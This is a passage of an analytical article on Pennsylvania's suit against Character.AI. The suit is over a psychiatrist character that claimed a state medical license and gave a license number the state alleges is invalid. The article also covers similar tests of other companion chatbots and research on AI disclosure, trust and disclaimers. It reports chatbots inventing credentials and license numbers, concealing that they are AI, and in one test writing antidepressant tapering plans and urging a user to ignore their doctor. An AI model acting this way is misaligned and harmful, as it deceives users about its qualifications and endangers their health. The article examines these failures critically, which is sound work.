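For its first lawsuit, the Department of State chose a very plain claim to hold a license, made by the psychiatrist character Emilie. The Department's lawyers filed the case, No. 220 MD 2026, in Commonwealth Court, a statewide court that hears suits by the state government. The court stamped the petition at 3:16 p.m. on Friday, May 1. Michigan Public's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026), an NPR report, gives the filing date as Tuesday, May 5, which was the day the suit was announced.

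The State Board of Medicine is suing Character Technologies, Inc., the maker of Character.AI. The company is incorporated in Delaware and has its main office in Redwood City, California. The petition that opened the case has 38 numbered paragraphs and makes one legal claim. Nearly all of its evidence comes from one conversation.

### The conversation with Emilie

According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's petition, the investigator opened his free account in Harrisburg and followed the site's prompts to create his own character, which he would use to talk to the others. The petition does not describe that character. He searched for "psychiatry," which returned many characters, and picked Emilie, whose public description presents the user as Emilie's patient.

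He told Emilie that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired all the time and unmotivated. The character mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether it could do the assessment itself, to see if medication might help. "Well technically, I could," it answered. "It's within my remit as a Doctor."

The character also said it had attended medical school in London, had practiced for seven years and was registered in Britain. The investigator asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, his home state. It answered "yes… I actually am licensed in PA" and added that it had done "a stint in Philadelphia". It then gave a license number, PS306189, which the Department's lawyers allege is not valid.

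The Department published no transcript with the petition and did not give the date of the conversation. Most of what the investigator typed appears only in paraphrase.

Some later accounts went further than the petition. Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI developer, alleging chatbots claimed to be medical professionals* (2026) reported that Emilie had claimed it could prescribe medication, and the law firm Troutman wrote much the same in an analysis for its clients. In the passages the Department quoted in its petition, Emilie claims only that it could assess whether medication would help. The inference is natural, since a psychiatrist who can make that assessment can normally write the prescription too.

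Governor Shapiro went further in a CNN interview that his office reprinted, describing the chatbot as "dispensing medical advice" and calling the information "really dangerous". The petition contains no medical advice except, arguably, the suggestion of an assessment, which a sensible friend might also make to a man with those symptoms. Shapiro also presented the suit as a way to protect "millions of children", but the petition does not mention children, and Character.AI had banned minors from using its chatbots the previous fall, according to Newsday.

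### How many people talked to Emilie

The Department alleges that Emilie had had about 45,500 "user interactions" by April 17, 2026, two weeks before the filing. Its lawyers did not define an interaction or give a source for the number. The total would represent about 4,550 conversations if an interaction is a single message and a typical conversation ran to ten messages, or about 45,500 if an interaction is a whole conversation. Either way, it would include repeat users and people outside Pennsylvania, so it doesn't show how many Pennsylvanians saw Emilie claim to be licensed.

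The petition's two larger figures cover the whole site worldwide. The Pennsylvania Department of State took the first, over 20 million monthly users, from a post about data systems on the company's blog. It took the second, over 18 million characters, from DemandSage, a website that compiles statistics. Even if every interaction with Emilie had come from a different person, those people would equal only about 0.2% of the site's monthly users.

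The petition doesn't give the number of characters that pose as doctors, which would be more useful than the total of 18 million. It reports only that the investigator's search for psychiatry returned a "large number" of characters, and some of those may have been patients or others who don't claim to be doctors.

### The legal claim

The Department relies on two sections of the Medical Practice Act, 422.38 and 422.10. Section 422.38 makes it unlawful for "any person" to practice medicine and surgery, or to "attempt to offer to practice" it, without a valid license from the board. To win under this section, the Department must show that Character Technologies is a person under the Act, that it practiced or offered to practice, that the activity was medicine as the Act defines it, and that the company had no license.

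It is easy to show that Character Technologies has no medical license. The company could not get one, because the Act's definitions, which FindLaw reproduces, make a medical doctor "an individual" with a license from the board.

The lawyers offered no argument that a corporation is a person under the Act. They also said little about how the company, rather than its character, practiced medicine. They claim it did so "by allowing" the character to talk with the public while holding itself out as a licensed doctor. That claim depends heavily on the word "allowing", which the company will presumably contest.

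The Act defines medicine broadly, as the art and science that aims at "the cure of diseases and the preservation of the health of man". The definition includes the healing arts, which cover diagnosis and treatment "in any manner whatsoever". Mentioning depression to a man who has just listed its symptoms might be a diagnosis under that definition or just ordinary conversation, and a court could take a long time to decide.

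Section 422.10 gives the Department a way to avoid that argument. It lists four kinds of conduct that the Act reserves for medical doctors (FindLaw, *Pennsylvania Statutes Title 63 P.S. Professions and Occupations*). The petition presents this list as the Act's definition of unauthorized practice, and each item has some counterpart in the conversation.

| Conduct reserved to medical doctors | Closest fact in the petition |
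|---|---|
| Practicing medicine and surgery | The character mentioned depression and offered an assessment |
| Purporting to practice it | It claimed that the assessment was within its remit "as a Doctor" |
| Using a title to claim authority to practice | Its public description was "Doctor of psychiatry" |
| Claiming that authority in any other way | It claimed a Pennsylvania license and gave a number |

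The lawyers spelled out only two of these matches, arguing that using the title "Psychiatrist" and giving a false license number are both unauthorized practice. "Psychiatrist" is not among the titles in section 422.10, but the list is open-ended and includes "doctor of a designated disease", which is close to Emilie's description. The license number is the stronger evidence because it requires no interpretation.

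Section 422.38 lets a court stop the unlawful *practice* of medicine, but section 422.10 lists practicing medicine separately from claiming authority to practice it. The Department treats everything on the list as unlawful practice. A defendant could argue that a false claim of authority alone isn't practice, and that the Department has therefore used the wrong section to stop it.

Section 422.38 requires no proof of injury, and the text the lawyers quoted does not mention intent or knowledge. The lawyers did not allege that the company knew what Emilie was telling people, though they might have tried to, since the Consumer Federation of America's letter about fake license numbers on the site was almost a year old by then.

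Pennsylvania's claim is much narrower than the one Kentucky brought against the company on January 8. According to National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026), Kentucky alleged that the chatbot was defective by design and unsafe for children, and sued under its consumer protection and privacy laws. A suit on those grounds has to address how the whole product works and how it affects people. Pennsylvania has far fewer facts to prove but takes a larger legal risk, because it needs a court to accept that a software company can practice medicine through a character.

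### What the state asked the court to do

The petition ends by asking the court, in one sentence, to order the company to "cease and desist from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery". The state did not ask for damages, which would have been hard to calculate without an injured person. Under section 422.38, an injunction is in addition to any other civil or criminal penalty, so the state did not give up those penalties by leaving them out of the petition.

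The section requires the court to issue the injunction if it finds that the company practiced medicine unlawfully. The injunction lasts until the company has a license. Since a corporation cannot become a medical doctor, the injunction would in effect be permanent.

It is less clear what the company would then have to do. It could delete Emilie, delete every character with a medical title, or keep them all and train its model to refuse questions about licenses. The Pennsylvania Governor's Office wrote about stopping bots from "posing as licensed professionals and providing medical advice", which is more specific than the petition but leaves open whether a fictional doctor could stay on the site if it made no license claim. The *National Law Review* article, by lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, describes the state as seeking a ban on characters that "purport to be health care professionals".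 The petition uses those words in its description of the site, but not in the request at the end.

The Pennsylvania Governor's Office announced that the state was seeking a preliminary injunction, which would bind the company while the case was under way. But the petition does not request one or contain the word "preliminary." A party normally asks for a preliminary injunction in a separate application that explains why the court should not wait for the end of the case.

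Two law firms repeated what the administration had announced. Troutman's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026) says the state is seeking both a preliminary injunction and a cease-and-desist order, and Dechert also mentions a preliminary injunction. Neither cites a second filing, and both may have relied on the press release. The state may have filed an application that neither firm mentions, or it may have planned to file one later. If the state filed only the petition, the company could keep Emilie online until the court decided the case.

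### What one conversation can prove

If the Act applies to chatbot characters, the investigator's single conversation may be enough to establish a violation. It is weak evidence of how often characters claim licenses, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time and the Department did not report whether the investigator repeated the conversation. If Emilie claimed a Pennsylvania license only once in every twenty times that someone asked, an investigator who asked once would still have had a 5% chance of hearing the claim. The one conversation therefore makes very low rates unlikely, but Emilie could make the claim anywhere from occasionally to always.

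Even that assumes he reported his first attempt. If he had questioned twenty characters, each with a 5% chance of making the claim, the chance that at least one would make it would have been about 64%. Shapiro told CNN that investigators had reached Emilie within a few minutes, which suggests few failed attempts. The petition has no information on failed attempts.

The administration's announcement suggests there was more evidence than the lawyers used. It refers to "characters", plural, that claimed to be licensed medical professionals, but describes only one claiming a Pennsylvania license. The others may have claimed licenses elsewhere or named no state. The Department has not published their names or what they told investigators.

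A news report suggests that the result was not a fluke. WNEP, a Pennsylvania television station, reported that "the bot" had given its staff the license number of an actual doctor, according to a headline in the news coverage that the Pennsylvania Governor's Office listed on May 6. If the station was talking to Emilie, as the headline implies, a second tester received a license claim from the same character, but with a different number. A real doctor's number would be worse for users than PS306189, because someone who looked up only the number would have found a real license.

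The investigator also steered the conversation by raising the subject of medication and asking about Pennsylvania. The petition does not show that Emilie would have brought up a license unprompted, and many users may never ask about one. This is a fair objection to treating the conversation as typical, but a weaker one to the test itself, because a worried patient who wants to know whether a doctor is real would ask much the same question and has the most to lose from a false answer.

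We learn even less about real patients from his conversation. He knew he was talking to software, so he was not deceived by Emilie. Some of the people behind the 45,500 interactions may have put off seeing a doctor because of what the character told them, and others may have been writing a hospital drama. The Department presented no users of either kind. The petition also doesn't mention the disclaimers that the company says it displays in every chat, so it offers no evidence on whether they work.

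The source of the false credentials is also unclear. Dechert describes Emilie as a user-created character, which is likely because users wrote most of the site's characters, but the petition does not identify the creator. The creator may have written the London medical school into the character's hidden definition. The model more probably generated the Pennsylvania license claim, because it came up only when the investigator named his home state, which a creator could hardly have anticipated.

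Who wrote the license claim matters for deciding who is responsible. Athni (2026), in *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals*, points out that the state sued only the company, not the person who created the character, and asks whether a developer is liable under licensing law for what user-created chatbots tell people. The state's position would be stronger if it could show that no user had written the claim. The investigator could see only the character's public description, but the company can presumably check the full definition in its own records.

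The Department could have answered several of these questions in perhaps a few days by having an investigator give the same prompts to twenty psychiatrist characters, five times each, and save every reply. The state could then have shown the court how often the problem occurred, rather than offering an anecdote. The lawyers may have decided that they did not need a rate, since the Act does not require a pattern. But a judge considering what kind of order to issue, or how urgently, might well want to know whether the problem involved one character or thousands.

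### The company's first response

On May 5, the day of the announcement, a Character.AI spokesperson declined to comment on the lawsuit but sent reporters a statement. In the version Michigan Public published, the company said its "highest priority is the safety and well-being of our users" and described the characters as user-created, fictional, and "intended for entertainment and roleplaying". The company said every chat carries prominent disclaimers that a character is not a real person and that users should treat everything it says as fiction. It said other disclaimers warn users not to rely on characters for professional advice.

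Route Fifty printed a longer version, in which the company also cited its "robust internal reviews and red-teaming processes". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a product misbehave to find its faults before the public does. The state's investigator had done something similar with a free account and a one-word search. The company did not say whether its own testers had asked a psychiatrist character for a license number.

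The spokesperson told White that the disclaimers were in place before the lawsuit. If so, they would have been on the investigator's screen while Emilie gave its credentials, though the petition does not record what the screen showed.

The company did not deny that the conversation took place, and in these reports it did not say whether it had removed Emilie or changed how its characters answer questions about licenses. Its statement emphasized the fictional setting, a more natural defense for Character.AI than for most of its competitors. Derek Leben, who teaches ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, said in the report that Newsday published that Character.AI explicitly markets itself as a site for fictional role-play, unlike general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

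Character Technologies gave reporters a statement within hours of the announcement. The notice attached to the petition gave the company 30 days from service to file a written defense or objections with the court. The Department's chief counsel certified that she had served the petition on May 1, by certified mail to the company's California office and in person on its registered agent in Delaware.

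## Five more companion sites, and whether users are misled

In June 2026, a month after the suit against Character.AI became public, White, working for Spotlight PA, repeated the state investigator's test on other sites. White chose 10 popular companion and role-playing chatbots by searching online articles and message boards. On each site, White picked a ready-made character or, where necessary, typed a description to create a doctor, then listed invented symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi) claimed to be licensed to practice medicine in Pennsylvania and gave false license numbers when asked.

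### Ready-made doctors and doctors made to order

The closest match to Emilie was "Dr. Jenna", an existing character on Talkie. Its page listed more than 37,000 "connectors", presumably people who had chatted with it, and more than 1,300 followers. After reading White's symptoms, it suggested depression and asked about family history. It claimed five years of medical practice and gave its license number as 12345, which most adults wouldn't take seriously. Anyone browsing Talkie could start talking to Dr. Jenna without writing any instructions, so users didn't have to tell it to claim to be a doctor.

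Replika and Nomi require each user to create a character. When asked whether it was a doctor, White's Replika character said it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. White then told it that it was a doctor and asked for a license number. It gave a false one and said, "Let's focus on getting you feeling better, shall we?" A user who has just told the software to be a doctor can hardly be misled about why it claims to be one. Still, the refusal shows that Replika's model could answer correctly, and one instruction from the user was enough to change its answer.

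White did not report whether the doctors on Janitor and Kindroid were ready-made. Janitor hosts characters written by other users, so its doctor could have been one of those or one that White wrote. In its reply to White, Kindroid referred to a character "set up as a physician", which suggests that White wrote the description.

According to White, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim under the same circumstances to be licensed. It is unclear whether White also told them they were doctors, which a fair comparison with Replika would require.

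The test shows that Emilie's answer was not peculiar to Character.AI, but it was small. White published excerpts rather than whole conversations and did not name the companion sites that made no claim. White also described no repeated attempts, and a site that passed once might fail on the next try. Because White looked for popular sites, we can't infer from five out of ten what share of all companion sites have this problem.

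In April 2025, 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* described similar behavior in therapist characters that users had made with Meta's AI Studio. The characters invented license numbers, practices and degrees when the reporter pressed them for credentials. Seven companies' products have now given this kind of answer, so the cause is more likely to be role-play in general than a fault in one company's model.

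### The companies' replies

Replika told White that it "is not a medical triage service and has never offered itself as one", and that people use it to talk through what is going on in their lives. The company also said it had "taken measures" to address "valid concerns" in Pennsylvania's lawsuit, but did not describe the measures. If it took them before White's conversation, they did not stop a user from getting a license number with a single instruction.

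Kindroid cited its terms of service, which say its products are entertainment and do not offer medical advice. It said the false number arose because the model produces plausible text to match the role, "the same way it would invent a fictional case citation", and cannot consult the state's registry. This explanation is accurate, but it amounts to an admission that the company expects a physician character to invent a license when a user asks for one. The passages White quoted mention no attempt to prevent this. Kindroid declined to comment on possible legal action.

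Talkie, Janitor and Nomi did not answer White's questions about their safeguards or about whether the task force might target them.

Replika and Kindroid both argue, in effect, that users know what kind of product they are using. White noted that many of the sites, including Character.AI, carry prominent labels describing everything a character says as fiction, while others put similar warnings in the terms of service that users see at the start. Apart from any legal weight these notices may have, whether users know what they are using is a factual question that researchers can test.

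### Asking a character whether it is human

Users who are unsure whether they are talking to a human can ask. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by putting 20 versions of questions such as "Are you a human?" to six AI models. Most of the researchers work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI systems. They asked each version ten times under each of 35 sets of instructions, for 7,000 text conversations per model.

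Most of the models acknowledged being AI almost every time when their instructions described a helpful assistant, but most did so less than half the time when the instructions described a 20-year-old woman named Jane. An order to stay in character lowered the rate further. When instructed never to admit to being AI, every model admitted it less than 1.5% of the time. Adding a rule that the model must always disclose when asked helped somewhat, but the rate under instructions never to admit it stayed below 25%.

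Jane has no profession, so the best evidence on professional roles is Diep's experiment. The overall disclosure rate was 36.2%, but it varied widely by role and model. Models playing a financial advisor disclosed in 60.1% of answers, compared with 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. Across the four professional roles, one model disclosed in 2.8% of its answers and another in 74.2%, and model size was a poor predictor of disclosure. The model a site chooses and the instructions it adds could therefore explain why some of White's ten sites produced license numbers and others apparently did not.

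A character that admits to being AI may still claim a license. Gausen and colleagues want models to answer truthfully whenever a user asks if they are AI, but would let them stay in role for questions such as "Are you a maths tutor?", because software can perform that role. "Are you a licensed doctor?" is worded similarly, but it has a factual answer that anyone can check in a state register. A character could therefore meet the proposed standard and still give users a license number. Diep's scoring has a similar gap because an answer that mentions being AI counts as disclosure even if it continues in the voice of a surgeon. Researchers testing for Pennsylvania's problem would ask each model for its license and count how often it answers that it has none.

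### Trust in medical answers from AI

The tests so far recorded what chatbots output. It is harder to determine whether people believe it. The user studies below all concern medical advice or AI-generated information in general, and none involved a chatbot that claimed to hold a license.

The closest study is an experiment that the Altoona Mirror cited in its report on the task force and wrongly credited to Oxford University. It came from the MIT Media Lab, Stanford and IBM. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues first described it in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), and *NEJM AI* published it in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The newspaper may have confused the experiment with a large study of medical chatbots that Oxford researchers published in February 2026.

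Shekar and her colleagues took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, answer them too. Four physicians graded the AI answers, and by their grades 56% were accurate and 44% inaccurate. The researchers then ran three experiments with about 100 people each. Every participant read ten questions, each with one answer drawn at random from the doctors' answers, the accurate AI answers and the inaccurate ones.

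In one experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones. In another, they rated the answers without being told the source.

| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trust (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
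| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, accurate | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, inaccurate | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

People rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, which shows that they failed to discount bad advice. The experiment does not show that people would rather follow a machine than a doctor, because the differences in the last column were not statistically significant. The Altoona Mirror wrote of "patients" who preferred chatbots, but the researchers recruited the participants online and asked them to imagine having the problem.

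The remaining experiment is the most relevant to false credentials. The researchers randomly labeled the answers as coming from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor with AI assistance, regardless of the true source. The labels had little effect on most ratings, but participants trusted accurate AI answers more under the "Doctor" label than under either of the others. The researchers found no such effect for inaccurate AI answers.

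The experiment is too small to give much support to the mildly reassuring conclusion that a false claim to be a doctor adds credibility mainly to sound advice. Only about 33 people saw each label, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on the inaccurate answers. The label also came from the researchers, in a survey of single questions and short answers. A character's own claim, made after an hour of friendly conversation, might be more or less persuasive.

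The experiments also don't test whether people believe that the software itself has official approval and that Pennsylvania licenses medical chatbots much as it licenses physicians. This mistake seems more likely on companion sites, where visitors have generally come to talk to AI characters and few should think that a human doctor is typing. A researcher could test for it by randomly assigning adults to a doctor character that claims a license or to one that denies having one, and then asking whether they would still make an appointment with a human doctor.

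### Whether disclaimers change anything

Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician who directs Penn State's Clinical and Translational Science Institute, told White she was not convinced the disclaimers get through to users. She said people bring their symptoms to chatbots much as they do to Google. Recent research provides only limited support for her view.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, surveyed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. The participants read 15 chatbot replies, seven of them with a disclaimer, about common problems such as chest pain and rashes. The share who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for replies with a disclaimer and from 41% to 89% for replies without one.

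This survey can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer, because the researchers did not vary disclaimers separately from accuracy, and the wording of the disclaimers differed from reply to reply. The reply at the top of the disclaimer range told a user with heartburn to ignore it because heartburn is never dangerous, then added that this was no substitute for a professional opinion. About 89% of participants wanted a second opinion, but 77% also disagreed that the advice was accurate, and the bad advice may have alarmed them more than the disclaimer did. A wrong reply about a rash had no disclaimer, yet about as many participants wanted a second opinion.

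Making the notice more visible may not help either. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory study by a high school student, collected 378 ratings from 52 people who read short advisory texts. The disclaimer appeared in ordinary type at the end, in bold at the end, in a banner at the top, or not at all. Its placement made no statistically significant difference to how much participants thought it had influenced them. Some took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence in the information.

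However, participants who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, not far below the 3.40 for bold type. If people report being influenced by a disclaimer that wasn't there, their reports about real ones are not very reliable. The two studies don't prove that disclaimers fail, but they offer little support to the companies that rely on disclaimers to keep users from being misled.

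Observers also differ on how visible the notices are. Character.AI and White called the site's disclaimers prominent. Gausen and her colleagues, who took a screenshot of the site in January 2026, noted that its "This is A.I." label was in small type. They suggested that the company may have made the label unobtrusive on purpose, to keep users immersed while technically meeting transparency requirements. The company may have enlarged its notices since then, or the observers may have looked at different ones.

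Chatbots can also show caution in the answer itself. For *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), Flathers, Noorily and colleagues put questions about 19 mental health cases to 41 models and collected 35,055 answers. They worded each case in three ways, as if a clinician, a caregiver or the person affected were asking. Many models gave the clinician something like a colleague's consultation and gave the other two hedged, simplified advice. But the researchers gave the models no role to play, and White's Replika character was also cautious until White told it that it was the doctor.

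### How accurate the advice is, and what people do with it

False credentials would matter less if the advice behind them were reliable. Kraschnewski told White that common AI models get nearly a quarter of diagnoses wrong, more than double the error rate of an average physician. The figure comes from *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), which she co-authored. White called it a May study, but the researchers had posted it by June 2025, and their data were older.

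The data came from a week-long competition at a university in the fall of 2024. The 34 participants asked four models real or imagined health questions and submitted 212 answers, which nine physicians divided among themselves and graded. The researchers counted an answer as accurate if it scored at least 3 out of 5 for validity, where 3 meant "average", and 76.2% of the answers did.

About two thirds of the answers came from one model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 73.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 84.6%, but on only 26 answers, and a small version of Meta's Llama 3 scored 50% on six. The organizers offered $1,000 for the submissions with the highest harm ratings, alongside prizes for the best answers, so some participants had a reason to look for failures. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* describes the questions as everyday health queries, a broader category than the diagnoses in White's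 report. Since the physicians only graded answers, the comparison with human error rates must be based on other research.

Newer models are much better at diagnosis. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) covered a study in which a model working from text alone outperformed a large group of physicians. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, tested 21 models and found that all reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant information. But the models did poorly at earlier steps, such as listing the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. None of these studies tested companion sites, which may use cheaper models and instruct them to entertain.

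A model's diagnostic skill may also be of little help to the person using it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), the Oxford study from February, tested 1,298 British adults on descriptions of medical situations. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or their usual methods at home, mostly web searches and their own knowledge. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly worse than people without an assigned chatbot. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do, from staying home to calling an ambulance.

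Information got lost in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out part of what the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of all conversations, but many users did not include it in their final answer. People evidently do not accept whatever a chatbot tells them. However, these participants were dealing with imaginary symptoms, and the chatbots had not claimed to be doctors.

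Conversations on companion sites can also go on much longer, which may make them riskier. When testers for Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) discussed mental health with companion chatbots, the chatbots at first discouraged harmful steps such as stopping medication abruptly. Later, two characters supported the test user in tapering off antidepressants under the chatbot's supervision and wrote personalized tapering plans. One of them also encouraged the user to disregard their doctor. A patient who believed such a character was a licensed psychiatrist would have less reason to check the plan with anyone else.

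## Whether licensing law applies to a fictional character

Character Technologies' likely arguments against the Department of State's suit are fairly clear from its statement to reporters, its filings in an earlier Florida case and lawyers' comments on the petition, although it is unclear what defenses, if any, it has filed. Several of these arguments would work well against one part of the petition but badly against another.

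### Who is practicing medicine

The company can argue that it never claimed to be a doctor and only hosted a character that a user had probably created. A hotel that rents its ballroom to a quack isn't practicing medicine. Some of the state's own language supports this comparison. In its petition, the state accuses the company of "allowing" the character to pose as a licensed doctor, and the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI Over Fake Medical Claim* notes that users can create characters that present themselves as professionals.

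The company could also argue that the Medical Practice Act applies only to human beings. The Act requires a court that finds unlawful practice to stop "him" until "he has been duly licensed", which is odd wording if the Act covers corporations, since they can never get a license. But Pennsylvania's general rules for reading statutes define "person" to include corporations unless the context clearly indicates otherwise. It would also be strange for the law to prohibit a man from posing as a doctor but allow a company to do so.

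A bigger problem with the hotel comparison is that Emilie's creator probably wrote very little of what Emilie told the investigator. Megan Garcia had earlier sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following months of conversations with Character.AI characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida wrote that user-made characters "rely primarily on Character A.I.'s programming and training data". She had to accept Garcia's allegations as true at that stage, so this was not a finding of fact, but it fits how language models work.

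The Pennsylvania Department of State offers a better theory than "allowing" later in its petition, alleging that Character Technologies practiced medicine "through the use of its artificial intelligence system". A company that set up a phone line on which a recorded voice claimed to be a licensed doctor couldn't blame the recording. But someone at that company would have approved the recording, and probably nobody at Character Technologies approved Emilie's answer. Character Technologies could use that difference in its defense, although the sections of the Act cited in the petition do not mention intent.

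If the creator didn't write the license claim, and nobody can sue a piece of software, then either the company is responsible or no one is. A judge who read the Act narrowly could accept that no one is, and leave legislators to fill the gap. Delaware has already passed a law that bars any "nonhuman entity" from using titles such as "doctor", according to the law firm Cooley. Character Technologies could cite that law as a sign that older statutes don't cover chatbots. But Brown argues in *No AI Law, No Problem* that licensing laws probably apply to AI tools as they do to people.

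### The comparison with an actor

Section 422.10 forbids anyone but a doctor to "purport to practice medicine and surgery". Read literally, this covers actors who play doctors, since they use medical titles, diagnose patients and would give a license number if the script included one. Nobody wants the State Board of Medicine to pursue them, so the Act must leave some room for fiction. Character.AI presents itself as a place for fictional role-play, and Emilie's description casts the user as the patient.

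Garcia's complaint also covered characters on the site with labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist". In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman thought these labels sounded "more like gameplay than the marketing of licensed services".

The comparison to a television doctor fails when a member of the audience has a real question. A television doctor diagnoses other actors. If he told a fan who described her chest pains to him off set that he was a licensed cardiologist, his role would not excuse him. On a companion site, users type their stories and their real questions into the same box. The investigator's messages could have come from a depressed man or from someone inventing a scene, and Emilie could have given both the same answers.

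A court would therefore have to decide whether holding oneself out as a licensed professional depends on the words alone or on how a reasonable user would understand them. If the words alone are enough, the state would win easily, but a licensing board would also win a suit against an actor for playing a licensed professional. The reasonable-user test is probably the better reading because it protects the actor. However, it would require evidence of how Character.AI's users understand its characters, and the petition has none.

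The Florida case helps the state somewhat. Judge Conway allowed a claim under Florida's consumer protection law to go ahead, partly because of the therapist characters, so in her view a role-play app can deceive people. But she noted that Garcia had never specifically alleged that her son believed those characters were licensed. She let the claim proceed because he had allegedly believed that the characters were real.

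### License claims that an investigator asks for

Emilie claimed a Pennsylvania license only after the investigator asked about one. In improvised theater, a partner asked that question is supposed to say yes. Language models are similar because, as Goldman notes, they tend to produce answers people want to hear. On this view, the state itself caused the violation. The investigator, the only person known to have heard this license claim, knew it was false.

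However, regulators have long tested businesses by posing as customers. An inspector who sends a teenager into a store to buy cigarettes also creates the sale he then punishes. Entrapment is a defense to criminal charges, and the Department's suit is civil. Even in criminal cases, giving someone an opportunity to break the law is generally not entrapment. The chatbot could also have truthfully answered no to the investigator's question.

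The exact wording of his question matters more than it would with a human suspect because it can steer a language model's answer. "You're licensed in Pennsylvania, right?" pushes the model toward yes, whereas "Are you licensed in Pennsylvania?" does not. The petition only paraphrases the conversation. If the full version shows that he asked a leading question, the company will have a better argument that the result was unfair.

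### Whether a disclaimer is enough

According to Dechert, Character Technologies argues that a user who has been told a conversation is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. This could be a strong defense in a suit for damages. For example, a user who stopped taking medication on Emilie's advice would have to explain why he ignored the notices in the same chat.

Pennsylvania is not seeking damages and does not have to show that anyone relied on Emilie. The disclaimer therefore helps the company only if it changes the meaning of the license claim itself. It might do so under the reasonable-user test, since a license number under a notice reading "fiction" means something different from the same number on an office wall.

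The notice is too general to correct a specific claim to hold a license. Suppose a fortune-teller has a sign reading "for entertainment only", and a client asks whether she is also a licensed psychologist. If she says yes and gives a license number, the client can't tell from the sign that this answer is false. A user who asks about a license may be trying to find out whether the notice applies.

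Several law firms have warned companies not to depend on disclaimers. Troutman expects regulators to focus on what the user experiences rather than on standard warnings, and McDermott's *Character flaw* concludes that disclaimers alone are insufficient. Both base this largely on Pennsylvania's decision to sue despite the disclaimers. That decision is evidence of the Department's opinion, not a court's.

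Cooley adds that regulators may use a disclaimer to show that the company knew the law. This would matter in a case where the company's knowledge is relevant, but, awkwardly, it would make a company that warned nobody look more innocent than one that tried. In May 2026, the New York Senate passed a bill that, Dechert reports, would prevent chatbot operators from escaping liability by telling users that the chatbot is not human. Pennsylvania's Act has no such clause in the sections at issue, so the company can argue that its notices count in its favor.

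### Free speech and the Florida ruling

The First Amendment restricts the government's power over speech, and Emilie produced only words. In Florida, the company's lawyer argued that "the medium makes no difference", according to Courthouse News. He cited lawsuits over suicides blamed on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons.

Judge Conway accepted part of this argument. She allowed the company to defend its users' right to receive speech, much as the US Supreme Court had allowed a beer seller to defend the rights of young male customers. But the company still had to show that its model's output was speech. The First Amendment protects video games, and the company's lawyers had compared its characters to video game characters, but she faulted them for not explaining how the two were alike.

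She also drew on a 2024 case about social media, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners let a language model decide which posts to remove. Conway thought Character.AI's output resembled that situation, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

Courthouse News reported that Judge Conway had said Character Technologies' language models are not speech, but she left the question open for later in the case. The company asked for permission to appeal immediately, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free speech organization FIRE. The case later settled. TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI* dates the company's settlements over harm to young people to January 2026. Conway's order does not bind courts in Pennsylvania.

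Goldman called the order plainly wrong, because words strung together are speech by definition, and thought the real question was who is speaking. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that Conway had started by presuming that the output expressed nothing and had overlooked some of the people whose rights were at stake. The critics are probably right that a court should not settle the matter by denying that sentences are speech. A Pennsylvania judge could instead assume that Emilie's words are speech and ask whether the state may still forbid them.

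### What the Supreme Court allows states to forbid

When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts normally apply strict scrutiny. The government must then prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. The most relevant recent decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on March 31, 2026. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking to them, challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors. The law allowed her to support a young client's gay or transgender identity but not to help the client try to change it.

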